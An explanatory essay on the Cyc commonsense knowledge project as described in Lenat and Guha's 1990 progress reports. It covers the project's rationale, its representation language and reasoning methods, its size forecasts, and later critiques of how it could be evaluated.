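# Cyc at its midpoint: the 1990 progress reports by Lenat, Guha and colleagues

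## What were the 1990 reports about, and why write common sense down by hand?

Cyc is a store of everyday knowledge, written in a formal language so that computer programs can reason from it. Doug Lenat and Mary Shepherd began the project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and planned to spend about ten years on it. They wanted to record commonsense knowledge, which nearly everyone has and reference books leave out, such as the fact that nothing can be in two places at once or that a person has to be awake to eat. Their staff typed it in by hand, one statement at a time.

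In 1990, halfway through the project, its leaders published two accounts of it. *CYC: A Midterm Report* (Lenat and Guha, 1990), in *AI Magazine*, described the lessons of the first five years, set out plans for the next five, and argued that the project might end after that. *CYC: Toward Programs with Common Sense* (Lenat, Guha, Karen Pittman, Dexter Pratt and Mary Shepherd, 1990) had appeared a month earlier in *Communications of the ACM*, for a wider computing readership. According to the first note in the *AI Magazine* article, the *Communications* article is a shortened version of parts of it, so a claim that appears in both has only one source. The outlook for the second five years appears mainly in the longer article. The *Communications* abstract covers the need for the project, its history, its language, its methods of inference and the contents of its knowledge base (the store of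 statements from which the program reasons), but includes no forecast.

American computer and semiconductor companies had founded MCC in late 1982, largely in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme to produce a new kind of computer by 1991. The companies pooled money for long-term research, which gave Lenat several dozen researchers instead of the few graduate students he would have had at a university. R. V. Guha joined after the project began and co-wrote the midterm report.

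Lenat came to the idea through two of his earlier programs. AM, the subject of his 1976 Stanford thesis, proposed new mathematical concepts, guided by hundreds of rules of thumb about what makes a concept interesting. Those rules were fixed, so he then built Eurisko, which could revise its rules as well. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown published an analysis of the limits of both programs and concluded that further progress would require a vast base of common sense. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, traced the ambition back to Aristotle and Leibniz and the hope of using logic to capture what happens in the world.

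### Programs that break

Expert systems were the programs that most needed help. They applied hand-written rules to one specialist field, such as medical diagnosis, and often performed well within it but failed on cases their builders had not foreseen. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) called such programs "brittle" in *CYC*, the project's published plan. They took the word from John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who had complained that these programs were hard to extend and usually gave no warning when a case was beyond them.

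Their example is a rule that a doctor might enter into a diagnostic program: if the doctor asks the patient "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, the program should conclude that the patient has x. The rule works in most cases, but the diagnosis goes wrong when someone lies about using illegal drugs or about insanity in the family. The builder can add an exception, but has to list by hand everything that people lie about, will probably miss something, and must revise the list whenever a new disease or a change in manners gives people something new to be embarrassed about.

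The rule looked sound only because human readers already know what doctors, patients and interviews are, and the program did not. To show this, Lenat and colleagues rewrote the rule with arbitrary symbols in place of the meaningful words: if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C).

Their remedy was to tie the rule's terms to general knowledge. An interview question is a kind of query, a query is a kind of communication, and answering one involves remembering. Each of these general concepts has conditions. The listener must understand the message, the speaker must want to convey it, and the memory must be accurate. Negating these conditions gives the exceptions without anyone having to list them: the patient misunderstood the question, misremembered, or did not want to tell the truth, or the doctor misunderstood the reply. General knowledge can also show that some exceptions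 are unlikely. Patients are people whom doctors serve, so a doctor probably isn't misleading the patient deliberately. This was an illustration using a handful of concepts picked for the purpose, and they gave no figures from a working expert system. It does explain what they meant by curing brittleness, which was to let a program fall back on more general knowledge when its specialist rules fail, as people do.

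### Why not let the program learn, or read?

Typing in common sense is slow, and in the early 1980s many researchers hoped a program could instead learn it from experience or read it in books. Lenat argued that a program would need that knowledge before it could start doing either.

One reason to give a computer common sense is that reading requires it. Lenat (1995), in *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*, later illustrated this with two sentences, "the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "the police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence". The grammar is the same in both, but "they" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second, and a reader can tell only by knowing something about police and demonstrators. The meaning of "pen" similarly depends on such knowledge in "the box is in the pen" and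 "the pen is in the box". Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases. Language models trained on text have since overturned that judgement.

Learning has the same problem. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues borrowed the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's observation that people mostly learn a new thing by finding something similar they already know and noting the differences. A child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car is doing this with the wrong comparison. As Lenat later put it, "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows," so someone who has very little to compare new things with can't learn much.

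A program needs knowledge before it can read and learn, but it also needs to read and learn to get that knowledge. The Cyc group's solution was to have people write in enough by hand to get the process going. They meant manual entry to be temporary, and forecast a switch to machine reading in the mid-1990s, after which Cyc would gain most of its new knowledge from text.

In 1990 Lenat and Guha put the claim more starkly. There is no shortcut to intelligence, they wrote, and no "Maxwell's equations of thought" waiting for a discoverer. (James Clerk Maxwell's equations compress the whole of classical electricity and magnetism into a few lines.) What a capable program needs instead is a great deal of knowledge, and most of it is unlike the contents of an almanac. They named three kinds:

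- Prescientific knowledge is what everyone picks up without study and no reference book prints, such as that animals dislike pain.
- Dynamic knowledge is know-how: scripts for familiar situations and rules of thumb for solving problems.
- Metaknowledge is knowledge about knowledge, such as how to keep the store in order, how to fill a gap in it, and when to drop one method of solving a problem and try another.

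*Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Cyc, also says the greatest obstacle to AI was that programs could not accumulate, apply and reuse general knowledge.

The argument rests on eliminating the alternatives, and the evidence against them at the time was mostly Lenat's own experience. In 1985 he and his colleagues wrote that decades of work on learning, automatic programming and language understanding had convinced them that none of these would scale up. They cited four publications, three of which Lenat had co-written. This first-hand evidence is useful, but it comes from a narrow run of programs. The circularity also proves less than they concluded from it. It shows that a learner needs something to start from, but not that this must be statements in logic typed in by people. For that further claim, they had little evidence beyond their own failures with the alternatives.

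### What Wellington must have known

How much does a reader supply without noticing? The 1985 plan has a two-sentence example, which the authors owed to McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Anyone who reads this takes it that Wellington outlived Napoleon and that he heard of the death. Neither sentence contains either fact. To get from one sentence to the other, a reader needs at least the following:

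- People react to an event only if they are aware of it and have an interest in some part of it.
- To be aware of an event, a person must be alive, and must either witness it or hear of it.
- A person lives for one unbroken stretch of time.
- Nobody can be in two places at once.
- News of what famous people do travels widely, and their deaths are part of that news.
- Such news is likelier still to reach other important people of the time, and anyone with a close relationship to the famous person.
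- Enemies and rivals have a close relationship in this sense, just as relatives and allies do.
- Napoleon and Wellington were important contemporaries and bitter enemies.
- European countries had been in regular communication for centuries.

The first conclusion follows because Wellington's sadness was a reaction to the death, which means he knew of it and was alive to learn of it. If he was in England, he was not on St. Helena, so he must have heard the news rather than seen the event. The news would have reached him because Napoleon was famous and the two men had been enemies. We would not expect Wellington to know if Napoleon's barber had died on the island.

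The group then asked why news travels at all. Someone saw the death or the body and told another person, and the news passed along a chain of tellings, some probably in letters or newspapers, until it reached Wellington. People need a motive to pass news along or listen to it. Listeners are curious, speakers enjoy the importance that news gives them, and whoever told a man of Wellington's rank could hope for a reward. To write that down, the group had to draw up a tree of human goals, with the preservation of the species, self-preservation and emotional well-being at the top. They called the tree incomplete and naive. Nothing in it explains why the death of a bitter enemy should make a man sad, which is all that the second sentence states.

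The example shows why the job looked so large, and also why the authors thought it finite. A program can usually stop at "famous people hear about other famous people", and needs the theory of gossip only when that fails. In the group's experience, the explanations soon ended in simple facts about motives, economics and everyday physics.

### From encyclopedia articles to microtheories

Lenat and Guha called Cyc the complement of an encyclopedia, because they wanted the knowledge that the writer of an article assumes the reader already has. The project did start with an encyclopedia, but just loading the text into a computer would have been of little use, since programs of the day could extract almost no knowledge from it.

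The plan in 1985 was to work through about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as unlike one another as possible. For each article the staff would do five things:

1. Translate what the article states into Cyc's formal language.
2. Move each fact up to the most general concept for which it holds.
3. Write down the unstated facts that a reader needs in order to understand the stated ones, and treat those in the same way.
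4. Do the same for whatever connects each sentence to the next.
5. Collect questions that a person could answer after reading the article, put them to Cyc, and repair whatever made it fail.

Lenat and colleagues first tried this on a three-sentence entry for coke, the fuel. The stated facts were fairly easy: coke is gray, hard, porous and mostly carbon. "Hard" took some thought, because coke is hard for a solid fuel but soft compared with diamond. Much more was left unstated, including that half a piece of coke is still coke and that people group fuels by what they do, regardless of how they look. The researchers had not expected so much of this unstated knowledge to be economics, such as the fact that people run an industrial process only if the results are worth more than what went in, which is why they turn coal into coke.

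Once the 400 articles were in, a team of 10 to 50 knowledge enterers, the people employed to write statements into Cyc, would add the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing. To enter Britannia metal, an alloy, an enterer would copy the record for pewter and change only what differs. The record for patients could start as a copy of the one for students, keeping the facts that both are people and both receive a service. Copying saves typing and keeps dozens of people consistent with one another, since someone who edits an existing record tends to use its terms in their established sense. It should also get faster as the store grows, because a close match becomes easier to find. Lenat and his colleagues hoped that Cyc would eventually do part of the editing itself by analogy. Given that medicine resembles warfare, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons, Cyc could take the concept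 of how well a drug works against certain bacteria and draft one for how well a weapon works against certain troops.

By 1990 the enterers started from a topic instead of an article. They wrote a microtheory of the topic, a set of statements that hold together under stated assumptions, such as a simple theory of buying. They tested it with short stories and questions that any human reader could answer. A test for the buying theory might be a story in which a woman buys a loaf of bread, followed by the question of who owns the loaf afterwards. When Cyc failed, the enterers added what was missing. They still used copying and editing, as they had in the earlier method.

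The early work suggests why they moved. Most of the knowledge assumed in the coke article turned out to be about fuels in general, and behind that, about physical objects, energy and economics. Almost everything the group wrote about irrigation likewise ended up under transporting, where they could then quickly add evaporation, clouds and rain as further cases. The article had been a roundabout way of reaching the general topic. Short encyclopedia entries also turned out to leave almost nothing for readers to infer between sentences (the three about coke could go in any order), whereas in a story, as with Wellington, readers have to infer much of the meaning there. By 1995 Lenat listed weddings, camping trips, business meetings and supermarket shopping among the situations the staff were writing up.

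The change made progress harder to measure. In 1985 the team had planned to measure it partly by how much of an encyclopedia they had encoded, but everyday life has no comparable list of articles to tick off.

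## How did Cyc represent knowledge and reason with it in 1990?

Cyc first stored its knowledge in frames, but by 1990 the people entering knowledge no longer wrote in that original language. A frame is a record for one concept, with named slots for its properties. Davies (1999), summarising a book on Cyc that Lenat and Guha published in 1990, reproduces the frame for Texas. Its "capital" slot holds Austin, "stateOf" holds the United States, and "residents" holds Doug, Guha and Mary. Frames suited the copy-and-edit method of entry. They were also fast, because a program looking up a fact about Texas had to search only one place.

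### From frames to logic

Many ordinary sentences do not fit into slots. One example from the book is "Bill is either a terrific fisherman or a terrific liar", which can't be used to fill in a slot on Bill's frame because it leaves open which he is. "Every married person married someone" doesn't fit because a slot needs a name, and the sentence implies that a spouse exists without naming one. Lenat gave further cases in 1995. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things, but a slot relates only two. Sentences about what one country believes another country wanted were even harder to fit into slots.

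Statements about other statements needed awkward workarounds. To record that the number of people living in Texas changes slowly, the group made a frame about the "residents" slot of the Texas frame, and then another about a slot of that new frame. For sentences that could not be expressed this way, they added a second language on top of the frames, a form of logic called the constraint language.

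A less visible fault of frames was that the meaning of a slot depended on the code that drew conclusions from it. If an enterer wrote "flies" on the frame for birds, only the code determined whether this meant that every bird flies or that birds usually do. When programmers changed the code, they also changed the meaning of statements that other people had entered months before. That is tolerable in a small program with one author, but Cyc was to have dozens of enterers and be used for decades.

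The 1990 reports describe the replacement, a version of CycL (the formal language in which Cyc's knowledge is written) that is close to first-order logic. In first-order logic, a statement names a relation and the things it holds between. Statements can be joined by "and", "or" and "not", and they can be about all things or about some unnamed thing. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate why the last ability is useful. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and do not share one mother. Logic makes this difference explicit, because the first statement begins "there is a king such that, for every Swede" and the second begins "for every Swede there is a mother such that". The rules of logic determine what such a statement means, regardless of how the program processes it.

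CycL also went somewhat beyond first-order logic by allowing statements about statements, and it kept growing after 1990. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, by Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, describes a later version in which a statement can generalise over relations and whole sentences as well as things. That version can also separate facts about dogs from facts about the term for dogs, such as who created the term and when.

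### Two levels

A more expressive language makes reasoning slower. Lenat and Marcus give an example that shows why. A person sees their daughter take her first step: is the person smiling? A general theorem prover, a program that derives whatever follows from a set of logical statements, can answer this from six commonsense rules:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.
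- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did it and what they did.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The prover starts by assuming that the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time. The first two rules give "people love their daughters", and combining that with the facts of the case gives "this person loves this child". After about half a dozen more steps it reaches a contradiction, so the assumption was wrong and the person is smiling. The search is short with six rules, but in a knowledge base of Cyc's size, nearly all the statements are irrelevant to any given question, and a general prover has no quick way to find the relevant ones.

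Cyc's designers used a distinction that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had drawn in 1969. *Epistemological level / heuristic level distinction* (Yuret 1997) explains that a knowledge-based system has to let people state whatever they need to and has to draw common conclusions efficiently, but one language need not do both. Cyc therefore stores its knowledge twice. The epistemological level holds it in plain logical form, and the heuristic level holds it in special forms that make inference fast. Yuret thinks the 1990 book mixed frames, used for speed, with logic, used for whatever frames could not express, because Cyc's designers did not appreciate this distinction at the start.

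A user asks a question at the epistemological level, in CycL. A translator called the tell-ask interface converts it into the forms used at the heuristic level, where special procedures work out the answer. New assertions (statements entered in the knowledge base) go through the same translator. Users don't need to know which procedure will handle their question, and programmers can rewrite a procedure without changing what the assertions mean.

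The midterm report illustrates such a procedure with a car. Whoever owns a car normally owns its steering wheel. Write (owner x y) for "the owner of x is y" and (part x z) for "z is a part of x". The rule is then:

(owner x y) ∧ (part x z) → (owner z y)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The axiom as printed in 1990 mistakenly ends in (owner z x), which would mean that the car owns its steering wheel.

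In many commonsense rules, a part takes on a property of the whole. For example, a steering wheel has the same owner and location as its car. At the heuristic level, Cyc replaces the full rule about ownership with a short note that "owner" transfers through "part", using a relation named transfersThrough. One procedure handles every rule of this kind. To find who owns a steering wheel, it looks up what the wheel is part of and reads off that thing's owner, without searching the rest of the knowledge base.

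Cyc had 20 of these special reasoners by 1989, according to Lenat and Marcus. One handles relations that chain, such as being located in something. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to work through dozens of links, from city to state to country and upward. The special reasoner stores the ends of all such chains in advance and looks the answer up in one step. Yuret points out that these procedures depend only on the form of an axiom and still perform ordinary deduction, so they make Cyc faster but don't give it a new kind of reasoning.

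In principle, Cyc could do without its special reasoners. Lenat, Guha and colleagues said in 1990 that removing the heuristic level would only slow the system down, but later evidence makes that hard to defend. Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort for questions that no special reasoner could answer. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat disclosed that the prover had run out of time on more than a million such questions in a row. His team quietly switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. This shows that the general method was not a working fallback, though it does not show how the prover would have done on easy questions, because every quicker method had already failed on the ones it received.

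Lenat wrote in 1995 that the group had also given up completeness of inference for speed, so Cyc was not guaranteed to find every answer that follows from its knowledge. How much it finds in practice depends on which special reasoners people have built, and by 2023 there were over 1,100. The team had to add speed piece by piece, much as it added knowledge. When Cyc got the right answers in a new field but took too long, the team showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided the cumbersome steps. Doing this for a project on chemical reactions led to a reasoner that only balances equations.

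### Belief by argument

The theorem prover's conclusion about the smiling parent could be wrong, because all six rules have exceptions. At first the Cyc group handled exceptions as many expert systems did, with certainty factors, numbers attached to assertions to show how likely each was to be true.

The midterm report explains the problem with numerical certainty scores. One person entering knowledge gives an assertion a score of 95, and another gives a different assertion 94. Both mean only "very likely", and neither has thought about the other's assertion. But if the two assertions conflict, Cyc will favour the first. The same two people might as easily have typed 94.4 and 94.6, and Cyc would then have favoured the second. Because any two numbers can be compared, the scores ranked every assertion against every other, which nobody had intended. Lenat later wrote that builders of expert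 systems end up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule slightly override another, and that the scheme becomes unmanageable when dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

The group dropped the numbers except where real statistics were available. Most assertions became defaults, which Cyc treats as true unless there is a better argument against them. An enterer who thinks one assertion is more likely than another records that as a further assertion.

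Plain defaults don't show how a conclusion weakens as the chain of reasoning behind it gets longer. If each step holds 95 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, a conclusion ten steps away holds only about 60 percent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that even sound logic can go wrong when the chain is long and each step is only usually true.

To decide what to believe, Cyc compares arguments. An argument is like a proof, except that it may rest on defaults, and it is valid as long as nothing it rests on has been overturned. The central axiom says, in slightly simplified notation:

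∃a [argumentFor(a, p) ∧ valid(a) ∧ ∀b ((argumentFor(b, ¬p) ∧ valid(b)) → preferred(a, b))] → true(p)

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not". The axiom means that Cyc believes a statement p if some valid argument supports it and every valid argument against it is less preferred than that one. If neither side's arguments outrank the other's, the axiom gives no reason to believe either p or its opposite.

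The midterm report gives the example of an animal called Sam. Cyc is first told that Sam is a land animal. Land animals have legs by default, so there is an argument that Sam has legs, and Cyc accepts the conclusion because there is no argument against it. Cyc is then told that Sam is a snake. This provides a better argument that Sam has no legs, so Cyc withdraws the earlier conclusion, and nobody has to delete or reword the rule about land animals. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a new fact can never cancel a conclusion already proved.

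The argument from snakes wins because snakes are a special case of land animals, and one of Cyc's rules of preference is that specific arguments beat general ones. Lenat and Marcus illustrate the rule with an example in which most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, the preferred conclusion is that he speaks Basque.

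Rules like this one are themselves assertions in the knowledge base. Guha (1990), in *The Representation of Defaults in Cyc*, explains that researchers' best ideas about how to rank defaults were likely to keep changing. The group therefore wrote those ideas down as knowledge that anyone could revise, on top of a simple logical mechanism that they hoped they would never have to change again. Cyc also needed records to retract its conclusions, so each entry in the system described in the book carried a justification and a list of whatever depended on it. If Cyc had gone on to infer that Sam leaves footprints, it could withdraw that as well.

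According to the midterm report, only about 5 percent of Cyc's knowledge was not defeasible, meaning that it could not be overturned in this way. Even common-sense rules that seem certain can have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus give the example that every person has a biological mother who is a different and older person. This rule must fail somewhere, or there would already have been infinitely many people. Their examples of statements without exceptions include the sum of two integers and the spelling of "misspell".

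### Microtheories

Cyc uses defaults to handle odd cases in a familiar setting, and microtheories to handle changes in the setting itself. For example, the rule "unsupported things fall" works in a kitchen but not in orbit. Someone entering the rule could list orbit as an exception, then helium balloons, then objects under water, but this would soon produce the endless lists that made expert systems brittle. Cyc instead puts the rule in a microtheory, whose stated assumptions might include being near the Earth's surface and surrounded by air, so the rule itself doesn't have to include those conditions.

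Microtheories also let Cyc hold theories that contradict each other. The knowledge base can contain both an everyday account of physics and a scientific one, and each only has to be consistent with itself. Lenat gave the example of the rule that people can usually see each other's noses, which seems to conflict with "you cannot see anything", a rule for total darkness. Cyc can import an assertion from one microtheory into another, but it must include any assumptions that the two do not share. When it imports the rule about noses into the microtheory for darkness, it adds the condition that there is enough light, so the two rules do not conflict.

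The group added microtheories late. At first it tried to strip each assertion of its context and put everything into one common pool. In the *Microtheories* section of the same review, Yuret notes that the 1990 book does not mention microtheories. They were therefore among the newest parts of the design in the midterm report, and Cyc already had a large body of assertions written without them.

### Wood and tables

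These assertions share a vocabulary drawn from Cyc's ontology, the scheme of categories and relations into which it divides the world. One basic division is between stuff, such as wood, whose pieces are also wood, and objects, such as tables, whose pieces are not tables. Once an enterer has classed wood, peanut butter and coke as kinds of stuff, Cyc can apply one general rule to infer that half a lump of any of them is the same substance, so nobody has to enter that fact for each one. Matuszek and colleagues found the division still in use about twenty years into the project, and noted that it holds only down to a certain size of piece.

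Well-chosen categories reduce the number of rules that have to be written. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995, and Lenat estimated that separating them pair by pair would take another million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A single assertion can replace those rules by stating that any two occupations are more or less separate unless one is a kind of the other. In their 1990 book, Lenat and Guha warn against complex properties such as "lays eggs in water", which need many rules of their own, and recommend building them from simpler parts that already have rules.

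Cyc can also use its ontology to detect nonsensical statements. In the later version that Matuszek and colleagues describe, the relation for biological motherhood accepts only an animal as its first argument and a female animal as its second. Cyc can therefore reject the statement that Julia gave birth to a prime number without a rule about numbers and birth.

### Will the pieces add up?

Cyc relied mostly on partial solutions. It had several partial theories of time, and special procedures for the kinds of inference that had come up most often. A critic might reasonably worry that a collection of partial solutions will not amount to common sense. Lenat and Guha replied that they did not need a complete theory of time or causality, only a tool kit of methods that together covered the common cases. People manage daily life without the general theories, which philosophers had sought for four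 thousand years, as Lenat later remarked.

That answer is fair for one topic at a time, but everyday questions usually mix topics. To say who owns a loaf of bread an hour after a woman bought it, Cyc must combine a theory of buying with a theory of what stays the same as time passes. Lenat compared microtheories to the plates in a suit of armour, which are small and rigid but form something strong and flexible when joined well. If that is right, the case for the tool kit depends on the connections between microtheories, which were the least finished part of the system.

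In 1990, Lenat, Guha and colleagues listed the choice between contexts as an unsolved problem. Cyc had no dependable way to tell which microtheory a question called for. Their first attempt at a context mechanism, from 1989 to 1991, was inadequate. It took too much work to spell out the assumptions of every context, put each assertion and question in the right one, and transfer knowledge between contexts whose assumptions differed.

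Lenat and Guha acknowledged two other gaps. Cyc's treatment of space was weak, a serious problem for a program meant to know that a person in England cannot see a death on St. Helena. Cyc also did little metalevel reasoning, which is reasoning about its own attempts to solve a problem. They thought the metaknowledge needed for this was essential, and CycL could by then express it, but Cyc still made little use of it.

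## How much knowledge and time did the authors expect to need, and how far had they got?

In 1985 the Cyc group estimated its work by counting encyclopedia articles. A one-volume desk encyclopedia has about 30,000, mostly one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues assumed that a knowledge enterer could encode one paragraph a day. They put the total at about 150 person-years, which implies a working year of 200 days. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, about five times as long on average, so encoding it at the same rate would have taken some 6,750 person-years.

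The 150 person-years covered only the knowledge enterers. The researchers were to write the first 1 percent of the articles and the first half of the commonsense knowledge. They expected to work much more slowly because they would be changing the language as they went.

The estimate also assumed that later articles would need less new commonsense knowledge. In the autumn of 1985 each new article required dozens of new commonsense frames. The group guessed that after the first few thousand articles this would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles, so the last 27,000 articles would add fewer than 3,000 frames. The group reasoned that each deeper layer of explanation only has to deal with the cases that the layer above it cannot handle, so the first few thousand facts would cover most cases.

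They expected to see the slowdown early. Their first big milestone was to finish the 400 sample articles, by which time Cyc would have about 10,000 frames, half of them very general. That is about a dozen general frames per article, fewer than the dozens they were then adding for each one.

Under the plan, the group would have to rethink the entire project if it had still not finished the 400 articles after a few years. If new commonsense entries kept coming at the same rate, that would itself be a finding about common sense, and the group would need a new way of organising the knowledge to stop it "from continuing to explode in size". The group could no longer measure its progress this way once it stopped working from articles.

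### A million down, a hundred million to go

By 1990 the plan was for the project to take a decade and two person-centuries (200 years of one person's full-time labour). In the abstract of their *Communications* article, Lenat and colleagues wrote that the intended knowledge base would have "on the order of" 10⁸ (a hundred million) axioms. The midterm report gives no final size, but in it Lenat and Guha reported over a million assertions so far and expected almost a tenfold increase over the next five years.

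The knowledge base then had 30,000 units, the group's name for its records of single concepts. (The match with the 30,000 encyclopedia articles is a coincidence.) It had about 4,500 types of predicate (relations such as "owner") and 5,000 collections (categories such as dogs). If a unit is roughly the same as a frame, Cyc had three times as many as the group had expected to have at its first milestone.

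The million assertions are harder to interpret. According to Whitten's *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (1996), before 1991 the team thought of the knowledge base as a set of triples, each with a unit, a slot and an entry, such as "Texas, capital, Austin". If most of the million were of this kind, Cyc had about 33 such facts for each concept, and many would have been very simple. The 1985 design also let Cyc work out the value of one slot from others and store the result, so it could hold more entries than people had typed.

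A larger count of assertions doesn't always mean more knowledge, either. Whitten noted that the knowledge base shrank when the team replaced several axioms with a more general one.

Even if the figures are taken at face value, tenfold growth from a million assertions gives only about ten million, a tenth of 10⁸. The table shows how fast people would have had to work to reach each total by hand. These rates are calculated from the published figures and did not come from Lenat's group. They assume a 2,000-hour working year and 200 person-years split equally between the two halves of the decade.

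| Target | Effort | Assertions per working hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million | 100 person-years | 5 | 12 minutes |
| Nine million more | 100 person-years | 45 | 80 seconds |
| All 10⁸ | 200 person-years | 250 | 14 seconds |

An equal split probably overstates the effort of the early years. Two person-centuries in a decade would require an average of twenty people. Whitten's list of staff who stayed for more than a year shows only seven people working on Cyc in 1988 and about fifteen in 1990, including a secretary but not Lenat. If the first half took 60 person-years and left 140 for the second, the rate would still have had to rise from about 8 assertions an hour to 32. Copying and editing might have provided some of that increase, but could not plausibly have raised the rate to 250 an hour, because someone also had to decide what was true and how to express it for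 each assertion.

### When Cyc would start to read

The plan therefore depended on the switch to machine reading, which Lenat and Guha forecast for the mid-1990s. In 1985 reading had been one of several fallbacks. If the people entering knowledge by hand looked unlikely to get near the end of the encyclopedia within about ten years, the group might hire more of them, rely more on analogy, or connect Cyc to a language program so that it could read some of the remaining articles itself. By 1990 Lenat and Guha expected most of the knowledge to come from reading. The midterm report suggested that the project could end after the second five years, but about nine-tenths of the intended axioms would still be missing then, so this was possible only if Cyc no longer needed people to type them in.

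On these figures, Cyc would have to begin reading with about a tenth of the knowledge it was meant to have in the end. That isn't absurd, since children learn to read long before they know what adults know, and the group had always argued that learning gets easier as knowledge grows. But nobody knew how much knowledge Cyc would need before it could read. It might have taken ten million assertions or a hundred million, or no number would have been enough if reading also needed something that Cyc lacked. Forecasting when Cyc would begin to read required an estimate of that threshold, which could not be derived from the number of assertions entered so far.

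Lenat and Guha graded the possible outcomes as good, better and best, with predictions extending to 2015. On the middle level, their answer was "Yes". They also saw some value in failure, which they said might show "whether the symbolic paradigm is flawed and if so, how" (quoted in Copeland's 1997 *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*). The symbolic paradigm is the idea that a program can become intelligent by manipulating symbols according to rules.

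In their book of the same year, according to the philosopher Copeland, Lenat and Guha gave the project a fifty to sixty percent chance of success, and Lenat predicted a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by the early years of the next century. Copeland saw little reason to take any such percentage seriously, because the project assumed that a computer could be generally intelligent, and nobody knew whether that was true. He also doubted that failure would be informative, since the project might collapse under the difficulty of the task without confirming or refuting the symbolic approach.

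### Hospital beds

Cyc already had a few users in 1990. Digital Equipment, a large American computer maker and one of the project's sponsors, had an application for working out how big a computer a customer needs. Lenat and Guha gave the example of a hospital. A salesperson who knows how many beds it has can guess how many patients and nurses there are, and so how much record-keeping the computer will have to handle, but a program can't do this if it treats "bed" as an arbitrary symbol.

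The example illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for it, because an ordinary expert system can also size a computer for a hospital if its builder includes a rule about beds. Cyc would be worth the trouble for customers nobody has written a rule for, such as a boarding school or a prison. One would have to try it on many such cases to learn how often it succeeded.

MCC also had a language project that used Cyc, which was important for the plan to have Cyc read, and the group was collaborating with academic researchers. This showed that other people found Cyc interesting enough to work with, but Lenat and Guha admitted that the evidence that it improved applications was still anecdotal.

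In 1985 the group had chosen a stricter measure. It would connect Cyc to expert systems, language programs and problem solvers, and see how much their performance improved. But Lenat and colleagues had an explanation ready in case there was no improvement, which was that Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve", the point at which added knowledge starts to bring benefits. That could well have been true, but it meant that a disappointing result before Cyc approached its final size would be only weak evidence against the project.

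### How could anyone check?

The midterm report contains no benchmark or controlled comparison. In principle, someone could have given a medical expert system cases its builders had not foreseen, such as patients who lie or misunderstand the question, and compared its diagnoses with and without Cyc. Even a small trial like this would have tested the claim about brittleness more directly than entering a million assertions did.

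A test of Cyc as a whole would have been much harder to design, for reasons Davis (2016) later set out in *Evaluating CYC*. A tester can give a translation program sentences and judge the results, but Cyc had no single job, and outsiders couldn't tell which problems would be a fair test. Checking a sample of its assertions for errors would reveal little, because people wrote them by hand and nearly all were presumably true. A tester would need to measure how much of common sense was missing, and nobody has a list of common sense to check against. Davis added that, besides having the right rules, Cyc must keep the wrong ones from diverting its reasoning, which is probably harder.

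In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted much of an issue to Lenat and Guha's 1990 book. The contents page, as reproduced in dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 61*, lists five reviews of the book alone, by Charles Elkan and Russell Greiner, Drew McDermott, Robert Neches, Douglas Skuce, and John Sowa. A sixth, by Mark Tuttle, also covers a book on commonsense knowledge by Ernest Davis, who later wrote the note on evaluation. Guha and Lenat wrote a 26-page reply, about twice the length of a typical review.

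According to the abstract in Greiner's *Other Recent Results*, Elkan and Greiner discussed the main decisions behind Cyc's language and how one might validate claims about the system's performance. Validation was the right question to raise about a project that was by then nine years old and had promised programs that break less often.

Guha and Lenat answered that Cyc was an engineering effort, "not an experiment whose sole purpose is to test a hypothesis". They were building a shared store of information for many programs to use. If the project had a central assumption, it was that content is the bottleneck in AI, and that researchers can get only so far by adjusting what they called "empty AIR" (architecture, implementation and representation). They had written new code only when existing code could not handle some piece of knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson quoted the passage on his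 blog, Overcoming Bias, and found the view reasonable. He argued that any project of this size would provoke disputes over its choices, and that none of Cyc's was obviously a serious mistake.

The reply is partly fair. People build dictionaries without first running a controlled experiment, and a dictionary can be judged by whether people use it. But judging Cyc by its use means looking at its applications, for which the evidence in 1990 was anecdotal. As Davis observed, the 1990 book dealt mainly with Cyc's architecture, so reviewers had to assess the project largely from the part its authors considered secondary to the content.

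Davis also recounts that the book's dust jacket credited Lenat and Guha with a handbook for ontological engineers, "2nd edition (1997)", a date then seven years away. They replied that this was a joke by the publisher that had surprised them, but added that something of the kind was "exactly what's wanted".

### Was the groundwork finished?

The forecast of tenfold growth depended on the hardest thinking being over. The group had spent most of its first five years on the ontology. According to Copeland, Lenat held in 1990 that only 20 percent of the project's effort still needed to go into fundamentals and the rest could go into entering knowledge. Copeland thought Lenat badly underestimated the problems, and he examined several of Lenat and Guha's published solutions.

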